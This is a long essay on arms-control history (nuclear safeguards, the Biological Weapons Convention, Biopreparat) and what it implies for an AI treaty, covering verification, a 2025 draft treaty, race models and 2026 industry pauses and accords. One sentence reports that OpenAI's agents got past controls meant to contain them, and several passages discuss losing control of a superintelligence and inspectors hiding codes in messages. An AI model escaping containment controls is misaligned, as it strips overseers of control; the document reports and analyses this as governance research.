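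IAEA inspectors try to detect a diversion of nuclear material before the state can finish a bomb. The agency's goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity of ready-to-use plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. It allows three months for material still inside used reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because these would take longer to convert.

If the inspectors find a problem the state cannot explain, they report it to the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The board decides whether the state has broken its agreement and can refer the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The council's permanent members kept their veto, so they can protect themselves or an ally, which Baruch had wanted to prevent.

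This system has failed in two ways. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it all accounted for, while Iraq worked on uranium enrichment at undeclared sites. The inspectors learned the extent of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice and take swabs to look for traces of uranium. Many states have accepted it, but the treaty does not oblige them to.

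Inspection worked in North Korea, where inspectors analysed samples in 1992 and found that the government had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The board referred the case to the Security Council the following year, but North Korea eventually left the treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons through years of sanctions. Iran's case also reached the council in 2006 and led to sanctions, a negotiated limit in 2015, an American withdrawal in 2018, and Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* points out that a technical problem stays solved once solved, but political progress can reverse almost overnight.

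### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, had none of this machinery. Members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they did not have to declare their laboratories, and the treaty created no agency to inspect them. A member that suspected another of a violation could consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

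The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. At about the time it signed, it was setting up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed biological weapons. The Soviet programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, at first found that explanation plausible. He later led the investigators who showed that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

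Other governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Some people who had worked in it said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. That assumption was wrong, but they had no way to check it under the treaty.

The breach only slightly weakens Joy's praise of Nixon's unconditional decision in 1969. It weakens his hopes for inspection more, because he cited work on the biological weapons treaty as a start. When he wrote, diplomats were still negotiating an inspection system for the treaty. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose defence and commercial secrets and would still miss cheats.

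The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Joy mentioned alongside the biological treaty, would have been a better model for him. Its permanent inspectorate has checked the destruction of declared stockpiles, and any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, though none ever has. But chemical weapons are easier to inspect because they are made in tonnes, from ingredients handled by an industry that keeps records. The technologies that worried Joy were closer to biology, where inspectors have much less material to count.

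### Why AI looked harder to inspect

Shulman and Armstrong doubted that nuclear safeguards would carry over to AI. An AI project needed only skilled people and computers, so checking an agreement would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both throughout the territory of every country that joined. McGinnis, whom Tomasik quotes in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, was also pessimistic. He wrote that an agreement to give up or regulate AI-driven weapons would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and that verifying a ban on nuclear weapons was already "beyond the capability of international institutions". Gubrud, writing in 1997 about nanotechnology as well as AI, was more willing to accept intrusive inspection, and thought nations would have to surrender some sovereignty to allow it.

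The public would also have to accept far-reaching surveillance, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it unlikely that people would do so for the sake of AGI risk alone. The philosopher Mark Walker expected people to sabotage any system that invaded their privacy too much, so he suggested that surveillance software automatically remove pictures of people and pass on only signs of danger, such as pictures of bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy did not think this would work, because researchers had repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data. They thought it more likely that governments would build large surveillance systems for other reasons, and that somebody could then use these to look for AGI projects.

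### Punishment that comes too late

Shulman and Armstrong's second objection would apply even if inspectors eventually caught every violator. Governments can punish a state for breaching a nuclear treaty, but a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand any sanctions. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs over 19 years, and none became invulnerable by being a few years ahead. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might amount to several generations of technology, enough for the violator to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely.

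The contrast with nuclear weapons is somewhat too simple, since North Korea's bombs have also helped to protect it from punishment. But they have not let it take over its neighbours or free itself from sanctions, whereas the violator that Shulman and Armstrong imagined could do both.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could produce such a violator. Destroying a rival's entire nuclear force at once would be extremely complicated, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off computer networks, and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon expects that even a country with an enormous economic and military advantage could not safely invade another nuclear power. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to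 reach important AI milestones so close together that none could reshape the world before the others catch up.

If Fearon is right, a country with a secure nuclear arsenal does not need to fear conquest by one that cheats on the treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would have less protection. But a nuclear arsenal would not be a usable penalty for cheating. Hardly any government would start a nuclear war because another had trained a forbidden model, so the threat would be hard to believe. Deterrence also cannot prevent an accident. If the secret project loses control of its system, the state that broke the treaty may be among the victims, and the punishment others had planned will make no difference.

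An AI treaty would need to detect violations earlier than a nuclear treaty does. Diplomats can still respond after inspectors discover a finished bomb, but on Shulman and Armstrong's assumptions, discovering a finished superintelligence would be useless.

### Machines as inspectors

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Shulman suggested in a 2009 paper that narrow AI or early AGI could also make inspection easier, by analysing the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping for signs of forbidden projects. Governments can collect far more recordings and messages than they can pay people to study. AI would remove that practical limit, though the surveillance would be no less intrusive.

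Shulman's other idea dealt with secrecy. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he considered what would happen if scientists could copy human brains into software closely enough for the copies to work as people do. A government could test a copy exhaustively until it was sure of its loyalties, then produce as many more as it wanted. Two hostile governments could each contribute copies to a joint inspection team. The team would run inside a program whose code everybody could read, which would protect it from tampering, and all its members would see the same information.

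These inspectors could go anywhere but tell the outside world very little. Their messages would have to be public and short so that they could not hide codes in them. Any member of the team could raise the alarm independently, so one government could not silence the rest. At regular intervals the operators would restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state, erasing their memory of what they had seen. In principle, a country that was not cheating could let them into its most secret laboratory and lose nothing.

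Arms controllers have tried a simpler version without AI. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices that would measure the plutonium in a weapon component and show only a green or red light, to keep the design secret. They built prototypes, but governments never put the system into use. One difficulty was that both sides had to trust the device. If one side built it, the other might suspect that it would always show green, or that it was secretly recording the measurements.

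Shulman's inspectors would have a similar problem. The governments would need to trust the computers as well as the copies running on them. Any inspector could also raise a false alarm to damage a rival, so somebody would have to investigate further, which might expose the secrets the system was meant to protect. He also recognised a worse danger, that a government with enough copies could assign one to watch every resident. This might help it enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

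His proposal also depends on advanced, trustworthy machines existing before the dangerous ones. Shulman and Armstrong likewise wrote that early AI could help enforce safety rules if it did not cause a catastrophe itself. They hoped it would give people a chance to "go slow" on the steps that followed, though it could not help with the first step.

### A draft treaty from 2025

Until recently, most writers who called for an AI treaty left its terms vague. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft one and borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Two years later, MIRI's governance team produced a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It calls for the United States and China to lead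 a coalition that would halt progress towards AI much more intelligent than people, possibly for decades.

Their inspectors would count chips and training operations. The draft sets two limits, shown below with the time H100 chips would need to reach them, assuming 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip.

| Size of training run, in operations | Rule | Time on 16 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
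|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 18 days | Up to 4 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years | 4 minutes to 7 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden | More than 5 years | More than 7 hours |

DeepSeek's V3 took about three times as many operations as the upper limit allows, so its developers could not legally train it again. People could keep using existing models.

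Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored building. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would not affect most people. Like the ban on national enrichment plants proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, it would make possession itself a violation, so inspectors who found 500 chips in an unregistered warehouse would not have to prove what the owner was doing with them.

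Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips by tracing sales, watching electricity use, listening to whistleblowers and demanding inspections. The coalition would track new chips from the few factories that make them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored buildings to check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

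The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would make the limits obsolete, perhaps suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone accounted for roughly two years of progress. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and informants.

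An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each country could also gather its own evidence about the other. Governments would respond to a breach with diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. Scher and colleagues cite past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements. The two most likely violators would therefore run the system for punishing violations. Baruch tried to avoid this by abolishing the veto, but Scher and colleagues accept it because they think no agreement could work without both countries.

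### Objections to the draft

Two months before the draft appeared, Vaynman and Volpe warned that inspectors who could verify limits on AI would also see a country's algorithms, training data and plans for using its systems, and so might learn its military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Their own proposal, which they called an "AI cartel", was for common standards on military AI. Companies would have a reason to join, since members could charge governments more and outsiders might lose access to valuable markets. The cartel would probably be easier to negotiate than MIRI's treaty, though it covers much less.

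Scher and colleagues admit that inspections might leak sensitive information. Devices on the chips could reduce the problem by reporting only whether a computer was training a forbidden model, much as Shulman's inspectors would report only violations. But both governments would have to trust the device. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the same in Utah. Yet the two countries never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms-control talks, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. Inspectors would also find it much harder to spot a copied model leaving a site than a missile leaving a factory.

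The research ban may be even harder to check. Scher and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers, but Biopreparat ran for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected, even though thousands of people knew it was breaking a treaty. An AI project might need far fewer staff and much less time.

Critics also worry that a state could use the tracking of researchers and computers to control its citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because one company might build a superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a reason to prefer their treaty to an uncontrolled race if superintelligence is close, but a weaker one if it is far away and the surveillance would start immediately.

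The most serious objection is that a government could expel the inspectors and start training at once, because the draft lets data centres keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose the milder version because it costs less, and they are optimistic that good verification and political will would be enough to stop a violator.

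Whether other governments could stop a violator in time depends on how large a training run would have to be to be dangerous. With 100,000 H100s, a violator would pass the draft's upper limit in seven hours and reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Matching the computation used to train Grok 4 would take about five months, which is longer than the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting missing plutonium. Other governments would know where the data centre was, so they would probably have time to act against a project of that size. But sanctions often take years to change a government's behaviour, so they might have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power's data centre.

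## Why states and companies would keep going

Inspectors and penalties would matter less if hardly anyone wanted to cheat. Most countries that could have built a nuclear bomb chose not to, and many relied on an ally's weapons instead. Shulman and Armstrong expected governments to show less restraint with AI if they believed in an intelligence explosion, because a country that fell slightly behind might never catch up.

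### What a short lead is worth

In the online discussion *AI arms race*, someone remarked that coming second in a nuclear arms race "is not so bad". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States and still became a superpower, because even the weaker of two nuclear powers can do enough damage in return to deter an attack. Shulman and Armstrong did not expect AI weapons to change this by themselves. A country with slightly worse drones than its rival can fall back on older weapons, including nuclear ones.

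Shulman and Armstrong worried about the pace of research. A government might set up an AI version of the Manhattan Project, have advanced systems to itself for a few months or years, and use them to speed up the rest of its research. A lead of a few months could then become a lead of many generations of technology. They thought a lead of only one generation was much less likely to let a country safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals.

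To see how long a lead might last, some early AI-risk writers looked at when the first five nuclear powers tested a bomb: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The gaps ranged from about three years to more than seven. The two shortest were special cases, because Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and British scientists had worked on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligence explosion made research a hundred times faster. A country with a three-year lead would make 300 years of progress at the old rate before anyone else began. Even a three-month lead would give it 25 years of progress, roughly the difference between an army of 1920 and one of 1945.

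The United States had the bomb to itself for four years but did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. Shulman and Armstrong thought the winner of an AI race could secure a monopoly with much less expense and loss of life than it would have taken the United States to keep its own. A government that believed this might want the monopoly for itself, and even if it did not, it would hardly trust a rival to have one.

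An AI lead may be shorter than the nuclear dates suggest, because finished models are easy to copy and open models have followed closely behind the best. Shulman and Armstrong recognised that much depended on whether the technology spread faster than the leader advanced. But the fear that a short lead might be decisive is enough to keep a government going.

Tomasik's *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on a discussion he had with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. Chalmers reports their consensus that the military would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

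### More to gain and more to overcome

Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to do. AI posed a greater danger, but controlling it would also require states to restrict greater benefits and accept more intrusion.

These writers thought that, with plenty of time and a careful, centralised effort, developers could very probably avoid an accident by abandoning risky designs for safer ones. But in a race, developers might not have that time. An accident would hurt everybody, while the benefits of being first would go mostly to the winner, so each competitor would be tempted to take more risk than was good for the world.

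Shulman and Armstrong argued that if a developer gives its AIs more computing power, they can work faster or in greater numbers, but people can no longer supervise them in detail. AIs working at that speed also need very general rules for making decisions, which make their behaviour harder to predict. The countries least worried about these problems would be the most likely to take the lead.

### The race to the precipice

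*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this temptation. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.7.

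Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

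Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, there are two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning safely. If one team then cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, a gain of about 0.01. But it also accepts a 1 per cent chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss for either team, so both make the cut.

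They keep cutting until both reach a safety level of 0.5. A victory is then worth only half as much, so another small cut would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005. In general, for *n* teams with enmity *e* and no information:

safety level = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Neither team gains from the risk it has taken. Each still wins half the time, as it would with full precautions, but half of the victories now end in disaster, so each team's average result falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Both would benefit from an agreement to be careful, but each would then have a reason to break it.

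### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens when teams know more. In one version each team knows its own capability, and in another every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
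| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose one safety level for every situation. When capabilities are public, the leading team can see how close the next one is. With an enmity of 1, it can take full precautions if it leads by 1 or more. If it leads by only 0.3, it cuts its safety level to 0.3, because otherwise it would be worthwhile for the second team to take more risk and overtake it. With two teams and a µ of 2, the lead is less than 1 in three races out of four.

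When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, which take large risks because they have little other hope of winning. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. This becomes unlikely as µ rises, since skill then counts for more relative to risk-taking. Public information can be safer than private information when both µ and enmity are low.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams, merging them, and favouring kinds of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. They also suggested that teams might sometimes do better keeping their progress secret, though they admitted that secrecy makes trust harder to build. This complicates arms control, because an inspector who tells both sides how close the race is, but cannot enforce any limit, might make them take more risks.

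"Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper that modeled a race between AI teams, found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. It described AI research at the time as close to the case with no information, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. AI companies now publish test scores with each new model, and outside groups rank the models within days. If the paper's finding is right, this has probably made the race more dangerous.

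### What the model leaves out

Each team in the model chooses a safety level once and keeps to it. One participant in *AI arms race* thought this unrealistic, because a company might spend far more on safety once its leaders believed their current work could kill everyone. Learning that they were close to AGI might make them more careful, the opposite of the model's result.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also gives every team the same outcome in a disaster. This fits human extinction better than a smaller accident. If an accident mainly hurt the company that caused it, that company would have more reason to be careful.

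The model is probably also too optimistic in assuming that everyone knows exactly how dangerous each safety level is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. The team that most underestimates the danger will cut the most precautions and so have a better chance of winning.

Teams in the model also cannot refuse to build AI, so it is of little use for judging a moratorium. Another participant in the discussion thought that nothing in the model was specific to AI and that it would describe a race for nuclear weapons or bioengineering equally well. The reply was that two countries that both forgo the bomb end up about where a close race would have left them, but with more money, whereas two countries that both forgo AI lose an enormous benefit unless the AI would have been disastrous.

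Researchers have since tested a similar race with players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round, so nobody could plan for the finish. The main finding was that falling behind led players to develop less safely. Players in an experiment are not risking their lives, so they may be more reckless than a government would be. But the finding fits the fear on which the model is based, that a rival close behind will gamble to get ahead.

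### Plans that one defector can ruin

Yudkowsky (2008) sorted plans for reducing AI risk by how many people had to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a country's voters or the United Nations. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money for a particular task.

Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology usually requires a unanimous strategy, which he considered impossible. If a hundred groups could build a dangerous AI, and each were 99 per cent likely to respect a moratorium, the chance that all of them would respect it would be only about 37 per cent. He compared the problem to dealing cards from a deck, since anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs.

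He classed slowing a technology down as a majoritarian strategy, which made it possible but very difficult. It might take decades, and he warned that history books make success look more likely than it is because they leave out most of the movements that failed. He classed speeding up a good technology as a local strategy. He thought raising a hundred million dollars for research on safe AI would be hard, but much easier than changing politics all over the world.

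Restraint by a majority is enough only if a single defector cannot cause a global catastrophe. Civilisation survived Soviet cheating on biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons, but Yudkowsky thought AI was probably different because he expected intelligence to improve in sharp jumps. The first AI to pass some threshold would then determine everything that followed, and if a careless developer built it, the care taken by the majority would not help.

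Yudkowsky's objection is a good argument against a moratorium that anyone can break from home. It is weaker against a moratorium on the largest training runs, because a handful of governments could enforce it. Those governments would still need to agree among themselves, but they would not need the agreement of every programmer on Earth. The objection will get stronger if better algorithms let smaller projects do the same work.

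Yudkowsky's own preference for a local strategy also had a drawback. If the first AI determines the future, any group that trusts itself more than its rivals has a reason to hurry. He wanted a careful group to come first, but careless groups can think they are careful. He eventually lost hope that anyone would make AI safe in time, and by 2023 he was calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium, the kind of unanimous strategy he had once dismissed.

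### Why investors would pay for it

Writers on arms control mostly had states in mind, but James Miller thought companies would race too. He thought investors might fund a project even if they expected it to kill them. In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, a MIRI interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he describes three possible results for a company trying to build AGI. It might fail and lose its investors' money, succeed and make them rich, or set off an intelligence explosion that makes money worthless, perhaps by exterminating humanity.

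Suppose a company has a 10 per cent chance of making its investors rich and a 90 per cent chance of failing harmlessly. Most investors will prefer other shares, which will probably do better. Now suppose the company changes its plan. It still has a 10 per cent chance of success, but it will destroy the world if it fails. This far more dangerous plan makes the company's shares more attractive. No other shares can beat them, because the company has succeeded in every future where money still matters.

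Muehlhauser asked why investors would not refuse to fund dangerous AI. Miller compared the situation to a mine that contains a valuable metal and also a Balrog, the fire demon from *The Lord of the Rings*, which might wake up and destroy civilisation. An investor who refuses to pay for the digging will probably not prevent it, because other people do not believe in Balrogs, and if this company does not dig, another company or an army will. The investor faces the same danger either way, so he might as well have a share of the metal.

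The argument is selfish but consistent. It depends on each investor making almost no difference, which is less true of a founder or a fund that supplies much of a company's money. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, Miller (2012) thought that controlling shareholders, who manage 83.2 per cent of private firms, would probably take account of futures in which money loses its value, while managers of public companies might neglect them. If that neglect was a problem, he suggested, it might be better for private firms to do the most ambitious AI research.

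Hanson thought Miller's assumptions were extreme. Miller had imagined one company building the whole system and remaking the world overnight, while Hanson expected an industry in which each firm improved a small part of the product. Miller conceded to MIRI that his analysis was worthless to anyone who thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely enough.

The AI industry has so far looked more like Hanson's picture, with several firms selling models that improve step by step. But this gives investors a more ordinary reason to keep going than a bet on the end of money. Each new model brings in customers, and a company that pauses may lose them to a rival long before anyone builds AGI.

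### Whether shared danger would help

Shulman knew the argument that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any attempt to slow AI down. He and Armstrong accepted that competition would be fierce, but thought an agreement might still be very valuable if it prevented a race, let developers take more care, and shared the benefits among all the powers. A country that expects a share of the benefits whoever comes first has less reason to take risks.

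Writing in 2013, Tomasik based his hopes for cooperation between rivals more on acting early than on shared danger. He thought governments were more likely to cooperate if they considered the problem decades before anyone could build AGI, because they could then negotiate without losing much ground. Most AI research still seemed to be public, so a country that waited would not fall far behind. A friend had warned him that discussing an arms race might start one, but he thought the idea was already too well known to contain.

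He also hoped that trade, tolerance and stronger international institutions would make nations less hostile. If neither Americans nor Chinese cared which of them built AI first, he wrote, they would have no reason to race. In the race model, this corresponds to zero enmity, and no team then has a reason to cut its precautions.

Tomasik acknowledged evidence against his own view, quoting Ted Greenwood's 1986 claim that no arms-control agreement had ever held back a technology that the United States wanted and could pursue at the time. If Greenwood was right, treaties had mostly recorded decisions that governments would have made anyway.

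Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) address the race more directly in *Against racing to AGI*. They reject the view, held by supporters of racing, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that racing increases the danger to the country that does it, that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well.

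Whether a government keeps racing depends heavily on how bad it thinks coming second would be. Suppose that racing raises its chance of winning, if there is no disaster, from 50 to 60 per cent, but also raises the chance of a disaster that kills everyone from 5 to 20 per cent. If it values its own victory at 1 and a rival's at nothing, racing improves its average result very slightly, from 0.475 to 0.48. If it values a rival's safe victory at 0.3, racing lowers its average result from about 0.62 to 0.58. So a government that dreads a rival's victory might race at a risk that a less fearful one would refuse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might tolerate even a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought falling behind was unacceptable.

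### Companies and governments in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise from the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly when capabilities are public, taking full precautions only when it is comfortably ahead.

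But companies did sometimes stop on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and paused work on its most capable models again in September, after its agents had got past controls meant to contain them. It also shelved a planned release. These pauses delayed OpenAI in a very competitive market, and the race model cannot account for them because its teams never revise their safety levels. They fit the prediction in *AI arms race* that a company would become more careful once its current work became frightening. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop for a danger that has not yet appeared in their own systems.

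On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing the frontier and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

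A company would lose little ground by admitting evaluators but might lose a great deal by slowing down alone, and nobody promised to do that, as the race model would predict. The replies still have some value, because Altman and Musk said publicly that they favoured a slower pace, which would make it more awkward for them to oppose a rule that bound everyone.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed. President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

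Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, doubts that the accord will slow the race. In his model, three companies go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power each devotes to research, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If every company instead uses a quarter of its computing power for safety but can go as fast as it likes, the chance is still about 54 per cent.

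These numbers are much less reliable than they look. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that his companies would race at the speed he had assumed. The model cannot show that AI is this dangerous, but it is more useful for comparing policies. In the model, a company that halves its research share arrives about four months later. If it alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the world gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

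Gan also tries to separate the two reasons companies race. Each wants the prize, and each ignores most of the harm its speed might do to others. If he removes the contest for the prize first, over 90 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule disappears. That share depends on which reason he removes first, and averaging over both orders lowers it to 65 per cent.

One way to remove the contest is to require every company to publish its discoveries immediately. Gan finds that the companies would then slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information could increase the danger, because learning that a rival is close behind gives a team more reason to hurry, while having to share every discovery gives it less. Goertzel and Pitt would have liked Gan's result, but Gan cautions that real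 companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

A common rule for American companies would also leave China free to continue. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which China called simply an AI dialogue. The next exchange is due by November. Neither government agreed to slow down, so the arrangement does not yet test whether shared danger can restrain a race. The nearest nuclear equivalent may be the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments took another nine years to agree on their first limits on missiles, while Gan's companies need a year and a half to finish their race.

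## How well the history was read

The early writers drew different lessons from a handful of events, and some used the same event to support opposite claims.

| Writer | Date | Precedent | How the writer read it | Conclusion for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 2000 | The atomic bomb | Failure | People should discuss limits before the machines exist |
| Joy | 2000 | American renunciation of biological weapons | Success | People can give up the most dangerous work |
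| Max More, Extropy Institute | 2000 | Spread of nuclear weapons | Failure | Worldwide relinquishment is a fantasy |
| Dyson | 2003 | Recombinant DNA moratorium | Success | None for AI in particular |
| AAAI panel | 2009 | Asilomar | Good model for a meeting | The long-term dangers need study but no urgent action |
| McGinnis | 2010 | Nuclear disarmament | Failure | Governments should fund safe AI instead of regulating AI |
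| Shulman and Armstrong | 2011 | Nuclear controls | Workable, because bombs need rare materials | States have more reason to control AI but would find it harder |
| Miller | 2012 | Nuclear weapons programmes | Hard to hide | Countries would cheat on an AGI treaty |
| Goertzel and Pitt | 2012 | Nuclear arms control | Slow, despite an obvious danger | A ban on AGI is very unlikely |
| Tomasik | 2013 | Arms control in general | Doubtful when a state wants the technology | Governments should start cooperating early |
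| Kurzweil | 2014 | Asilomar guidelines | Success | Similar guidelines can help keep AI safe |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | 2015 | Technologies under international regulation | Often successful | Regulation deserves support, but relinquishment does not |
| Grace | 2015 | Asilomar | Mixed | The parallel is close in some ways, but the biologists did not act years ahead |

Of these writers, only Grace set out to write a history. Most of the others were arguing about technology and wanted a historical example.

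### Two readings of the bomb

More and McGinnis treated nuclear weapons as proof that controls fail. More did so in two sentences of his reply to Joy, a press release titled *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000). Shulman, Armstrong and Miller instead argued that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because a bomb project needs materials and plants that other countries can find. This comparison makes sense only if nuclear controls have worked at least tolerably well. Sotala and Yampolskiy, summarising other people's arguments, included both views on one page of their survey. They wrote that cooperation on nuclear disarmament had been very difficult and, a few paragraphs later, that AGI was much harder to detect than nuclear technology.

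A pessimist could argue that governments failed to control nuclear weapons even though they could count plutonium, so they would certainly fail to control AI, which has no comparable material. That argument is consistent, but it implies that finding a material chokepoint for AI would not help much. If nuclear controls instead succeeded because of plutonium, then the bomb does not prove that bans fail, and the obvious next step is to look for something in AI that is as scarce.

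At least two people considered controls on computer hardware. Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, argued that progress in computing depended on a small number of expensive chip factories, which nobody could build in secret and governments could easily regulate. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy some existing ones, though he later decided this would not work. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed both proposals only briefly. Branwen's point about the factories has held up better than most of what his contemporaries wrote about hardware.

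McGinnis and More also measured success differently. McGinnis judged arms control by disarmament, and on that measure he had a good case, since the nuclear powers still have about 12,000 warheads. More judged it by the spread of weapons to new countries, which governments have been much better at limiting.

### The forecasts of the 1960s

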